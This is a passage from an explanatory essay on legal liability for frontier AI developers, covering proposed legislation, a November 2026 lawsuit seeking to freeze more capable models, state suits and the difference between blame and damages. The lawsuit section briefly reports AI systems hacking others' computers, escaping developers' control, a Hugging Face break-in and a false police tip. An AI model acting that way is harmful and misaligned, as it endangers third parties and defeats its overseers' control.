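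Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would put some of this into law. Developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, and the government could stop a dangerous model from being trained. A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was weaker. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would seldom succeed, since nobody can measure the risk reliably, and a judge hearing the case in June might not regard a defect that appears only in extreme cold as imminent. Some people want the burden of proof reversed, so that developers would have to show a model is safe before releasing it.

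The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic conceded the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Injured people in the United States mostly sue under state law, so a broad override could take away their claims along with rules like California's.

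### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

No legislature has ordered AI companies to stop building more capable systems, but four nonprofit groups are asking a court to do so. On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best systems they had that day, and from letting AI direct research into more capable AI.

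The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over unlawful or unfair business practices. It suits a case like this because a court can order a company to stop something without waiting for a catastrophe. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint lists five practices as unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
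- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes as harm to public health and enjoyment.

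Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". It also cites the Hugging Face break-in and the false police tip as evidence that the companies already lack control. The warnings could matter a good deal, because knowledge of a danger can be decisive in public nuisance cases. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing that it was dangerous.

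But the paint companies knew about a poison that was already making children ill. Amodei's 25% concerns the future of a whole technology, and a judge may want proof that a particular practice is likely to cause serious harm soon. Using a company's candour against it is also somewhat perverse, because a rival whose leaders said nothing would be harder to sue. If executives learn from this case to keep quiet about the danger, the public will be worse informed.

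The groups must also show that they have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes this one more plausible. The companies may argue that legislators already decided what developers must do when they passed SB 53. That argument looks weak, because SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

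The order itself will be the hardest thing to win. It would have one state judge halt the most advanced work of five companies while developers elsewhere carried on, and judges usually leave decisions of that size to legislators. The incidents in the complaint would much more easily justify a narrower order, such as a ban on running hacking tests on a live network.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and no defendant had filed an answer. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to reply after they receive the papers.

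Other plaintiffs want less sweeping orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking a court to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Such an order would come very close to requiring OpenAI to show that these models are safe before training them.

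Caution has also exposed developers to a lawsuit under competition law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a September suit claiming that the four companies broke the law by agreeing to slow down.

### Damages without blame, and blame without damages

A company may owe damages although nobody there deserves blame, and it may deserve blame although it owes nothing.

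| | Owes damages | Owes no damages |
|---|---|---|
| **Deserves blame** | Alder, which knew of the danger and caused a million deaths | Aspen, which made the same decision and had a mild winter |
| **Deserves no blame** | Cedar under strict liability, after running every known test | A careful developer whose system harms nobody |

Cedar would pay damages to compensate for the harm, not as a punishment. It chose to run the system and hoped to profit from it, so it seems fairer for Cedar to bear the loss than for the families of the dead to do so. Aspen owes no damages because no one was harmed. Only a law against taking the risk, such as McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide or a national ban on hiding test results, could apply to Aspen.

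A court would probably find Birch negligent for skipping a routine test, and Birch would owe the same damages as Alder even if its staff never suspected the danger. Zimmerman and Rosen would say that those staff may deserve no blame, but they need not object to the damages, because a court can decide whether the company met a standard of care without deciding what anyone there deserves.

Also, the company pays the damages, though some of the blame belongs to particular people. If Alder went bankrupt, its shareholders would lose their money and most of the victims' families would get nothing, but the managers who read the test result might keep years of salary and bonuses.

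Weil wants damages to work like a price, so that a developer goes ahead only when the benefits are worth more than the harm. This is a sensible way to influence companies. But people who believe in a right not to be put at risk will deny that a developer may endanger anyone it can afford to compensate. Even if a company had set aside enough money for every victim's family, it would still have risked the victims' lives without their consent.
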